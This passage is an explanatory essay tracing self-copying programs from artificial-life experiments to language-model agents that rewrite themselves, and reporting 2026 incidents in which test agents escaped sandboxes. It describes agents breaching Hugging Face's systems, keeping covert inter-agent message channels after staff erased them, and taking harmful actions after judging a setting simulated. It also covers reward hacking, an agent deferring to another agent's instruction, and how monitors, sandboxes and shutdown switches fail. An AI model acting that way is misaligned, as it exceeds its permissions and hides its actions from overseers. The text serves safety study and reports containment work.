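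To test whether the copying programs that took over had been present from the start, the researchers stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 epochs. Copiers had taken over in only three. When the researchers planted a working copier in the initial population, it took over within 128 epochs in 22 per cent of runs. It failed in the others partly because it was often the second program in a pair, where the first could destroy it. Takeovers were about as common with mutation switched off. The researchers concluded that copiers arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another, not because of lucky starting conditions or mutation.

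Two years later, some of the same researchers revised this explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test that recognises individual copiers in *BFF*. It runs a program with random partners through five rounds of copying and checks whether the results still resemble the original. They used the test mainly on a version of BFF with a single copy instruction, and found that about one random program in 29 million copied itself. When programs interacted, the first copier appeared after about five million programs, only about six times faster than with random sampling.

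With a better choice of random bytes, drawing programs at random produced a self-copying program faster than interaction did. When half of the bytes were instructions, one program in 450,000 could copy itself. Knierim and colleagues therefore concluded that a copier needs interaction to take over a population, but not to appear. The 2024 experiments could not distinguish a copier's appearance from its takeover because they detected only takeovers.

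Random mutation produced copiers as well as interaction did only when the mutations favoured useful bytes. When Knierim and colleagues repeatedly changed one byte in 100 to any value with equal probability, they had to test about 440 million programs to find a copier.

### Where it worked and where it failed

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried other languages. In a version of Forth, almost every run produced a takeover within 1,000 epochs. Copying was unusually easy in this version because a single byte could copy itself into the neighbouring program.

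The more important test for Ray's claim used the instruction set of a real processor, the Zilog Z80. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled a grid with random 16-byte programs. At each step, an emulator, software that imitates the processor, joined two neighbouring programs and ran 256 instructions. Programs that copied themselves appeared, spread across the grid and later lost ground to better copiers. The early copiers used the stack, the processor's temporary storage. The emulator placed the stack at the end of the joined pair's 32 bytes, so any program that stored a value there also wrote into its neighbour. Later copiers used instructions that copy a whole block of memory at once. The researchers do not give a success rate for the Z80. In a similar experiment with the Intel 8080, the copiers seemed always to consist of the same two bytes repeated.

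No self-copying programs emerged in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. Its programs remained almost completely random after billions of executions. The shortest copier the researchers could write by hand was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant that allowed a 25-byte copier, but none emerged there either. When they planted a handwritten copier in either version, it often took over, so SUBLEQ can sustain copiers even though they apparently don't arise in it readily.

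Length is the most likely reason. The chance that two random bytes match a particular pair is one in 65,536, but for a particular sequence of 25 bytes it is about one in 10⁶⁰. The odds of getting a working sequence are better, because more than one would work. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspect that length matters a great deal but is not the whole explanation.

### What remains of the brittleness argument

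In *The Virtual Computer*, a section of his 1991 paper, Ray doubted that real machine code could support much evolution, partly because so few possible programs work. The BFF results weaken that argument because, even at a rate of one in 29 million, a computer can easily try enough short programs to find one that works. The Z80 results are more direct evidence against Ray's view, because programs written in a real processor's instructions arose from random bytes and then improved. Those programs were so short that many mutations probably fell on bytes they did not use, whereas the x86 figure applies to longer programs with more code to break.

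But the Z80 programs ran in a forgiving environment. If one tried to write outside its 32 bytes, the emulator redirected the write to an address inside them. The emulator also reset the processor before every run, so no program could crash the system for the others, and there was always a neighbour to overwrite. On a real computer, a random program that writes to the wrong address is likely to crash or be stopped by the operating system. To spread between real computers, a program also has to find files or network connections and use them correctly, which takes far more than a few bytes. Ray was wrong if he meant that a real instruction set cannot support evolution, but he seems right that random mutation is very unlikely to produce an evolving virus on an ordinary computer.

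None of this weakens his main safety argument, because all of these programs ran inside interpreters that gave them no disk or network access. But the Z80 copiers lack one of Tierra's protections, which is that no real processor can run its organisms' code directly. The bytes of a Z80 copier are valid instructions on a real Z80, so these copiers, like the viruses in IBM's laboratory, are contained only by the barrier around them.

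In the BFF and Z80 experiments, self-copying programs appeared without anyone writing one, a case that earlier precautions had overlooked. Ray, Cohen and the researchers at Xerox knew they were working with self-copying programs because they had written them. A rule that covered only people who write such programs would not have applied to the BFF and Z80 experiments. Anyone who runs large amounts of random or mutating code that can overwrite other code has to allow for self-copying programs appearing on their own.

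The brittleness of code protects only against random changes. It did not stop programmers from producing thousands of WannaCry variants, and language models can now make deliberate changes too.

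## 2023–2026: evolution and copying among language-model agents

A language-model agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that runs it. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that normally stay fixed after training. The program gives the model instructions, connects it to tools such as a command line, and stores its notes. To count as a digital organism, an agent would have to copy itself, pass on its differences from other agents, and leave more or fewer descendants because of them. Software is easy to copy, so the harder questions are where the differences come from and who or what selects among them.

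### Edits instead of mutations

A random mutation changes a byte without regard to its function, but a language model can read a program and propose a change that makes sense. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes an early system of this kind, Evolution through Large Models, in which language models trained on code produced the mutations.

Three random changes in a row, each with one chance in 200 of leaving a program working, succeed about once in eight million attempts. If a model got only one edit in ten right, a rate chosen for illustration, three in a row would succeed once in a thousand attempts. A model can therefore be a mediocre programmer and still do thousands of times better than chance. It can also edit ordinary code, so no one needs to invent a language that tolerates mutation, as Ray did. The brittleness of ordinary code therefore protects real computers much less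 from a model's edits than from random mutation.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, the 1984 game in which programs fight over a simulated memory. Earlier researchers had evolved Core War programs without language models, but most of their methods worked only in small memories.

Kumar and colleagues, of MIT and the company Sakana AI, start with one program and evolve a second that beats it. In the next round they evolve a third to beat both, and so on. Within a round, their software keeps a grid of programs sorted by how many processes each one starts and how much memory it accesses. It picks a program at random, prompts OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to improve it, and runs the result in battle. The new program enters the grid if its square is empty or if it scores higher than the one there. Because programs compete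 for squares only with others that behave similarly, the grid preserves unusual, weak ones that may lead to better programs.

The score rewards both surviving and killing. In a battle between two programs, each gets one point if both last to the end. If one dies halfway, it gets half a point and the survivor gets one and a half.

Without evolution, GPT-4.1 mini wrote weak Core War programs. A program it wrote in a single attempt beat 1.7 per cent of 294 human-written opponents on average, and sets of eight programs together beat 22 per cent. When the researchers evolved a separate program against each opponent for 1,000 steps, the resulting set beat 89 per cent. Evolution had the advantage of far more attempts, but the model's edits were evidently good enough for selection to improve the programs. Most of the evolved programs were specialists, and on average each beat or tied only 28 per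 cent of the opponents.

Programs from later rounds, which faced more predecessors, did better against opponents they had never met. One of them beat 80 per cent of the human-written programs. Across 96 separate runs, the programs became slightly more alike in performance, but their code stayed as varied as before. Recognising such programs by a fixed piece of code, as virus scanners do, would therefore require many signatures for similar behaviour.

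On average, the most successful programs ran many processes at once. Kumar and colleagues point out that an opponent has to halt all of them to kill the program. The researchers had rewarded survival without asking for programs that were hard to stop.

None of these programs is a digital organism in the full sense. Some copy their code around the simulated memory during a battle, but software outside the game selects which programs have successors and prompts the model to write them. Kumar and colleagues also say that the code cannot run outside the simulator, because both the machine and its language are artificial. Ray made the same argument for Tierra, but his organisms could not translate themselves into the code of a real computer, whereas a language model can translate between programming languages. In *Digital Red Queen* the model only returns text, which goes to the simulator, so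 safety depends on the software that handles this text as well as on the simulator.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

In Core War the model edited programs that had no model of their own. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let agents edit the programs that they themselves ran on. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead. Their system keeps an archive of agents, which begins with one, and repeats four steps:

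1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. The system discards agents that do not run or can no longer edit code, and adds the rest to the archive.

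The first agent had only a command line and a simple file editor. After 80 repetitions, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20 per cent for the first. On a second collection, Polyglot, the rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had learned to attempt a task several times and choose the best result. Progress was slower when the original agent made all the changes, or when the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive.

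The language model never changed during these runs. When Zhang and colleagues later put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into both the first agent and the best one, the first solved 19 per cent of tasks and the best solved 59.5 per cent. The improvement must therefore have been in the surrounding program, which each agent had inherited from its parent with changes. The agent bred on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which was not used to select it, so its SWE-bench score was not just the luckiest result among many agents on a noisy test.

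These agents have heritable variation and write their own successors. But they reproduce only when the software that keeps the archive picks them as parents, and they cannot alter that software. If somebody stops it, the agents stop reproducing.

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox with a strict time limit and limited network access. They monitored the changes, did not use the agents outside the experiment, and found no sign of harmful behaviour. Their archive also records every agent's ancestry, so if a change turns out to be dangerous, they can find all the descendants of the agent that introduced it. The record helps only after somebody notices the problem, and until then the faulty agent can still be chosen as a parent.

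Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if the tests leave out something important, such as safety, the system may make agents worse in that respect over successive generations. Other designs give agents more control. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while it is working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions two others, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting agents change the selection procedure in future. That seems unwise without some other check, since an agent could then raise its score by changing how the system scores it, much as the evolved program did when it deleted the answer files for its own test.

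### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024 as an experiment in which agents would earn money, pay for their own computing and reproduce without human supervision. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the experiment for about four months and conducted two interviews with its developers.

Each agent ran in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides a program's code and data even from the computer's owner. The agent issued its own cryptocurrency token and promoted it on the social network X. The agent could reproduce if the token's total value reached $500,000. If the token did not reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent was supposed to destroy itself and transfer its remaining money to a common fund.

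Offspring inherited a randomly altered copy of a settings file, which covered things such as how often to post and how to phrase prompts. All the agents used the same language model but differed in these settings and in their memories, which stored the messages each agent received.

Selection worked through the price of the token, which depended mostly on human traders' enthusiasm. The original agent had two offspring, Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one members. The average number of offspring per agent therefore rose from two to three, then fell to 0.7 and 0.25. By May 2025 only the original agent was still alive, with about $114,000 in its wallet. There were only 13 births, and prices swung with the market, so nobody could tell whether any inherited setting had helped.

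People did much of the adapting. Automated traders called snipers bought up new tokens the moment they appeared, which ruined the earliest launches. The developers wrote a patch that spread each launch over seven candidate tokens and kept the one the snipers had affected least. When legitimate buyers complained, the developers wrote a second patch that launched candidates at random times and abandoned any that looked suspicious. Hu and Rong compare this arms race to the ones in Tierra, but here programmers designed the defences, just as people had designed WannaCry's variants. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), people who held a parent's tokens also voted on the characteristics of its offspring.

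Hu and Rong are most impressed by Adam and Eve, two agents that began with identical settings. When a developer suggested giving their offspring traits proposed by the community, Adam posted that it wanted no features for human interaction in its line, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate memories. They may be right, but a language model can also give different answers to the same question, and two agents are too few to tell which explanation is correct. A person, Tong, then made the difference heritable by turning the disagreement into two sets of rules for the agents' descendants.

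The memories also left the agents open to manipulation. Hostile users got an agent to repeat an insult by sending it many times. The users' messages changed how the agent behaved, whereas Ray had called the messages his organisms exchanged "just data".

Hu and Rong report that Spore.fun's developers had a killswitch that could end any agent at will. Their abstract nonetheless describes agents that operate without human oversight, and *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) cites Spore.fun as an example of agents that no human can intervene to stop. The protected hardware kept out the computer's owner but not the developers, who had written the software. X could also suspend an agent's account, and without an audience the agent would have had trouble raising money for its computing.

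### The argument that selection favours dangerous agents

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems can undergo natural selection even if people do all the copying. He expects companies to adapt agents to different jobs and give them different limits. One company may tell its agents never to break the law, while another tells them only to avoid getting caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will tend to earn more, and competitors will copy them. He also expects companies to check their agents less as months pass without a visible mistake, because checking costs money. Eventually, he argues, AI systems will design their successors, and a generation may take minutes rather than the decades it takes in humans.

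Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, because they will outcompete any safe ones that developers build. His remedies include designing agents' motives carefully, limiting what agents can do, and creating institutions that encourage cooperation.

His argument depends partly on what counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates it, applies the word to any trait that expands AI systems' influence at people's expense. By this definition, a system is selfish if it helps people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand. Such a system could reduce human control without resisting attempts to switch it off. A program that evolves to survive removal is a much narrower danger and needs separate evidence.

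In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a PNAS paper on what they call evolvable AI. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which whatever can spread survives. One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a system of digital organisms. They think current research is moving in that direction, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine. In their view, the ability to evolve may be a more important threshold than human-level intelligence.

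They also think breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals, mainly because farmers select for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, while developers select for cognitive capacity (quoted in Boudry, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*). The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where some of the paper's authors work, also warns that this may erode control.

Another reason is that developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in a million uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has only a 1 per cent chance of seeing the failure, while a million copies, each used once a day, will produce one a day on average.

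The paper also warns that imperfect measures against an evolving system will breed resistance, as antibiotics do. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, the paper proposes restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection so that it does not reward deception or loss of control.

### The reply that developers are breeders

The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but denies that it is close. He and Simon Friederich had argued in *The Selfish Machine* that AI systems are domesticated, and would become a grave danger only if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. Boudry points out that people chose the tests that largely determine which agents have offspring in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Developers, customers and regulators mostly want obedient and helpful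 systems, so those are the ones that get copied.

Müller and colleagues object that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can modify a model whose weights are public, and some people will select for evading filters or attacking computers. Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of breeders with different aims. A criminal who breeds a harmful agent still chooses its traits, so the harm comes from the criminal's intentions and not from blind evolution. The distinction is sound, but it does little to help someone who has to remove the agent. People wrote WannaCry's variants too, and the original kill-switch did not stop the ones that skipped it.

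Boudry also compares language models to chess programs, which have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only output moves, whereas an agent with a command line and a network connection can use greater ability to affect the world in many more ways.

Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that a language model gains nothing by misleading anyone, because succeeding would not affect its future copies. Developers who discover deception normally train against it. Müller and colleagues think deception is dangerous even if it did not evolve, because it could give a system leverage over people and help it start replicating.

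A developer may create such feedback during testing, though Boudry is right that most deployed models have none. Ofria was a breeder in Boudry's sense, and his organisms still evolved to play dead in his test. A developer who tests many variants and keeps those that pass will also favour any variant that behaves well only during tests. Human control over selection therefore ensures only that systems do well by the developer's measure. This kind of evasion may take much longer to appear in agents, if it appears at all, because Ofria's population could produce far more variants than the 80 in a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

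### What a copied agent passes on

Copies of a fixed model have the same weights, which is another reason to doubt that agents are evolving. If an operator deletes 99 of 100 such copies, the survivor has the same weights as the deleted ones, so its own copies will be no harder to delete.

This argument holds for the weights but not for the rest of the agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its success rate on both collections of tasks by changing only the program around the model. An agent that copied its notes, instructions and tools along with its model would pass on any differences in them, including some acquired during its own life. If its notes recorded how operators had found other copies, its descendants could start with that knowledge. People can also retrain a model whose weights are public, and copies of the new version inherit the changed weights.

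Such an agent also would not have to wait for a chance mutation. With a new generation every hour, a population of 1,024 would take about 41 days to produce a one-in-a-million mutation. If a model that was trying to avoid deletion found a working method in one attempt out of 100, the same population could produce about ten resistant copies in the first hour. Nobody has measured either rate for agents on real networks, but even a modest success rate would make a small population much less safe than it was for Ray.

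The condition that most worries Müller, Steels and Szathmáry is the ability to copy. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions, and others in which models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host machine. They concede that this ability did not come from evolution. It is also not enough to sustain a population, because outside a test each copy would need a computer powerful enough to run the model, and would have to keep access to it after the owner noticed.

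### Evidence that would decide between them

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking a system for five things:

- Can it create new copies or instances of itself?
- Do its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to the next version?
- Can it vary them, for example by rewriting or retraining?
- Does anything select among the variants, such as tests, market success or survival?
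- Can it act on its surroundings through a browser, a command line or rented computers?

This list helps in deciding which systems to watch. It does not settle the dispute over whether a developer's tests or survival in the wild determines what spreads, because Rana and Singh count both as selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, has most of the listed properties, but Boudry would still call it breeding.

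To show that agents are evolving in the way Müller and colleagues fear, investigators would have to find copies that nobody had ordered, follow them for several generations, and show that inherited differences made some of them harder to remove. They could test this by using the same removal method repeatedly. The first survivors were probably just lucky if the method works as well the second time, but probably passed something on if it works less well. People might have modified the agents in the meantime, so investigators would also need to know who or what made each change. Rana and Singh want developers to keep such records of ancestry, but an agent that had escaped its developer would be unlikely to update its own.

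Boudry's view would gain support if unauthorised copies kept dying out and the variants that spread were always ones people had chosen. Karl Ulrich, in an article in *AI and Ethics*, suggests a helpful measure, a limit on replication rates modelled on the reproduction number in epidemiology, which here is the average number of new copies each copy produces. If this number stays at 0.8, one escaped agent leads to about five agents in total, including itself, before the line dies out. If it stays above one, the population can keep growing. In Spore.fun the number had fallen to 0.25 by the fourth generation, and the only agent in the fifth left no offspring.

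This evidence may come too late, since the second removal would reveal resistance only after it had spread. Researchers could look for resistance earlier by running the same experiment on a closed network. Boudry supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, which goes further than Ray's advice to sterilise digital organisms before putting them to work. Such a ban would be easiest to enforce against people who build replicators on purpose. An ordinary agent that can rent computers and install software might be able to copy itself even though nobody designed it to. That is a good reason for two of the limits Rana and Singh propose: no agent may acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision.

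## 2025–2026: isolating and stopping autonomous agents

An agent barred from renting computers can still use all its other tools. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) considered a much stricter arrangement for AI systems that might become more intelligent than people. Researchers would develop and study these systems inside a simulated world before deciding whether to let them into the real one. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of the talk that became the paper, he wanted the simulation to receive no outside input and contain no clue that it was a simulation.

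Chalmers's plan resembles Ray's for Tierra, where Ray had to keep his organisms' code from running outside. Chalmers also wanted to keep the system from learning about people, because a very intelligent system that could see how its observers reacted might talk them into releasing it.

He raised the main objection himself. Researchers can learn from the simulation only by observing it, which lets information out, and what they see can change what they do. When he announced the paper, he wrote that a superintelligence that wanted to escape from a virtual world almost certainly would.

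Watching Tierra was harmless because its organisms could not persuade anyone. Language-model agents do not meet Chalmers's conditions. Their models are trained on text that people have written, so they contain a great deal of information about people before anyone puts them in a sandbox, and people want to do much more with an agent than watch it.

### Old safeguards and their successors

Developers therefore isolate agents only partly, using safeguards that mostly have a counterpart in artificial life.

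The sandbox is the counterpart of Tierra's interpreter. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a presentation. Tierra's interpreter handled only 32 instructions. An agent's sandbox has to work like an ordinary computer, with an operating system and whatever programs the task requires, so it has far more places where a fault could occur. Code that gets out will also work outside, as the viruses in IBM's laboratory would have. Tierra's organisms could find a fault only through random variation, whereas an agent can read the manual for the software around it and look for one.

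The sandbox also encloses less than Tierra's interpreter did. The interpreter ran the whole organism, but an agent's model usually runs on its developer's servers, and only its actions take place in the sandbox. This makes the agent easier to stop, because it cannot choose further actions once the servers stop responding. But the sandbox needs at least one opening, for the connection to those servers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises organisations that test its Claude models for hacking ability to allow no other connection by default, and to keep the keys that authorise this one outside the sandbox.

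Ray's advice to restrict peripherals is much harder to follow for agents. People can observe a digital organism in a sealed environment, but companies use agents to read mail, change code or place orders, and each of these tasks requires a peripheral. Developers therefore have to decide which tools are worth the risk, and a tool can have peripherals of its own. If an agent has no network connection but can use a service that does, its isolation depends on that service as well as on the sandbox.

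Tools also let outside text reach an agent. Ray could call his organisms' messages "just data" because each installation ran them only inside its interpreter. An agent that reads a web page or a note from another agent may take a sentence in it as an order, and no interpreter reliably separates data from orders. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. One agent stopped because it doubted that an action was authorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to.

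For autonomous agents, limits on running time and computing have taken the place of limits on network traffic. Ray's charge for requests worked through selection, but charging an agent will not make later agents use fewer resources unless the model is trained on the results. A hard limit like Ackley's works immediately, but like his, it restricts each individual and not the group. If a hundred agents may each run for an hour and can share what they find, they have a hundred hours between them.

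A tight budget is also a bigger drawback for developers than it was for Ray, because the tasks people most want to hand over are often long. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that persistence lets a model solve difficult, open-ended problems but gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Small chances add up, as they do with broken kill-switches in a large bacterial culture. If an unwanted action has a one in 10,000 chance of happening at each step, it is more likely than not to happen in a task of 10,000 steps. OpenAI paused its employees' access to one long-running model after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. It restored limited access after adding a monitor that examines the whole course of a task instead of single actions.

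Tierra's reaper has two rough equivalents for autonomous agents. One is a time limit, which ends every run and, like the reaper, doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. The other is for the operator to revoke an agent's credentials, the passwords and keys that give it access to services. This works wherever the agent is running, but only for credentials the operator controls. An agent that has found someone else's password can use it until that person changes it.

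The reaper's task was simpler because it didn't involve effects outside the soup. Ending an agent's run does not recall an email or delete a program the agent installed on another computer. The operator has to find out what the agent did and undo it separately, if that is still possible.

### Containing a worm for study

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a program that was both a worm and an agent to test whether it could spread, so they had to confine it. On average, it copied itself to about 20 of the 33 machines on their test network in seven days. They could not follow Spafford's suggestion of an environment unlike any existing computer, because they wanted to see how the worm behaved on ordinary systems.

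They ran every experiment in a virtual network and had the hypervisor, the program that creates and runs virtual machines, enforce its limits. If a worm takes complete control of a virtual machine and switches off its firewall, the hypervisor still controls which messages may leave. The worm cannot change the hypervisor's settings from inside unless the hypervisor itself has a fault. Cohen's access controls in 1983 gave no such protection because they were part of the system that his virus took over.

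Guan and colleagues also used launch attestation, which generally means checking at startup that a system is running the approved software in the approved configuration. This guards against a different danger, that somebody runs the experiment in a misconfigured environment.

The researchers also limited access to the worm's code to their own team, under the university's oversight. They told university officials how sensitive the experiments were so that the officials could help defend the equipment against intruders. The worm had built-in features to limit its spread, and the researchers left out improvements that would only have made it harder to detect.

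Extra layers of containment help most if they share no part that can fail, as with a second kill-switch in a bacterium. A hypervisor's network rules, a restriction on who may have the code and a limit built into the worm have little in common, so a single mistake is unlikely to defeat all three. The limit inside the worm is probably the weakest, because an agent that can edit files may be able to change its own code.

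None of these layers would help against a similar worm that somebody else released. A company can cut off an agent that uses its servers, but not one that runs on a model whose weights are public. Guan and colleagues withheld some details for this reason, and are arranging for the university to vet researchers who ask for the code.

### Three failures in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes during tests of their hacking ability and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed it kept the agents off the internet. OpenAI was not running its usual monitors on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

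According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. Dubach dates the end of the agents' access to 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs six days later, on 19 July, after one of its own security alerts, and then quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. Ackley's argument that a receiver should defend its own boundary seems to hold here, because Hugging Face's defence was the only one working during those six days.

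OpenAI had already interrupted the agents once without understanding what they were doing. The agents had been leaving one another messages on a shared internal service, which failed under the load on 4 July. Staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the rebuild erased the messages. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had found another way to leave messages. One team had noticed the messages in late May, but the leaders who handled the failure did not know how important the messages were.

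Unlike a worm or a bacterial culture, the behaviour could return even if no copy survived the clean-up, because the same model, given the same tasks and similar surroundings, could develop it again. Removing every running agent is therefore not enough if the operator then starts new ones from the same weights under the same conditions.

Unsolved tasks contributed to the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in this test (22 per cent), but those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Agents that used an unusually large amount of computing did most of the damage, so a tighter limit on computing would probably have helped. Giving the agents an acceptable way to stop might have helped more, and OpenAI now trains its models to report a broken or impossible task instead of trying ever riskier methods.

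On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three security tests. Shimomura would have called the test environments a design without assurance. An outside partner had built them, and everyone assumed they had no internet connection. The models were told this too, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Nobody stopped these runs while they were happening. Anthropic found them afterwards by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later found a fourth case, from January 2026, that the search had missed. One model stopped its own attack when it concluded that the target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. The Office of Rep. Casar, in the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic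 had started its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It has since searched about 481 million transcripts and reports finding no other case as serious.

On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access, which the company believed it had blocked. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI had strengthened its network controls after July, but a configuration error remained.

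### Faster alarms and more layers

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. During tests, it now runs a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious ones. If a model tries to break out or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

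Anthropic also asks its partners to check the sandbox's configuration before every test. Before a series of tests begins, they should have the model itself try to escape, without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also make sure that each task can be solved, and tell the model not to use the internet rather than that it has no access. If the sandbox is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, but a model told that it has no access may treat real systems as part of the exercise.

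OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls designed to prevent a single breach from opening a path to the internet. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This process could take an hour, whereas Cohen's virus took over a computer in less than half an hour on average in 1983. OpenAI eventually wants severe alarms to trigger a shutdown automatically. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing that the monitored models use.

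Monitors can also be wrong. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the transcripts of its incidents. The ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but others, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious case because they concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. Chalmers worried that a confined system might persuade its observers, and here a model's reasoning misled an automatic observer, apparently without the model trying to do so.

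Penalising whatever a monitor detects during training may teach the model to avoid detection instead of avoiding the behaviour, much as Ofria's test favoured organisms that played dead. Anthropic says it modified its training classifier to avoid this. OpenAI recommends hiding a model's reasoning from the automatic graders used in training, so that the model has less incentive to disguise it.

Developers cannot simply trust good behaviour in tests, because models often identify tests as tests in their output. When Anthropic simulated its most serious incident, two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs, always after describing the setting as simulated. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to track such recognition and set levels at which it would block further progress.

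### Stopping the training run

Stopping a single agent does not change the model it runs on, but training does. OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face incident. Training then reinforced this behaviour. If an operator deletes misbehaving agents but lets such a training run continue, later versions of the model may misbehave more.

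Anthropic tested this link by training a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training. Rewarding cheating can therefore have this effect, though Anthropic does not claim that it was the only cause of the real incidents.

Developers can undo training more easily than biologists can undo evolution in the wild, because they save copies of the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to game its rewards. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier copy. Ray could restart Tierra from saved genotypes in the same way. Both methods depend on noticing the problem before every saved copy has it.

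After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of any such run on a leading model before continuing it. Ideally, the document would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that such rigour is difficult for AI because new behaviour appears at each level of ability.

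IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes OpenAI's proposed safety guidelines for training frontier AI, which would make runs easier to halt. Several senior managers would review the safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a serious alarm in time, the run would pause automatically. Like the Deadman switch in bacteria, the automatic pause makes stopping the default when a signal is missing, so a dangerous run would not continue just because an engineer was asleep.

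The guidelines also call for records of where a developer has used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade another model. Such records extend the idea behind the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, since one model can influence another without being its parent. Investigators would also have transcripts that nobody could alter. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models.

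In November, OpenAI described a switch called Control Room, which can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. It is part of the system that runs the models, so it does not depend on each job having a working shutdown procedure. The Xerox stop packet was just as quick in principle, but it relied on every segment of the worm responding. The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated system gives the order. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work stops automatically, without waiting for a person, if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

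OpenAI had by then moved this training offline. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes several layers of isolation and how the company used its strongest models to attack them. Those models looked for ways out of virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should be separate. Shimomura did not carry out this kind of test at the Tierra workshop, although it can reveal only the faults that the attacking models can find.

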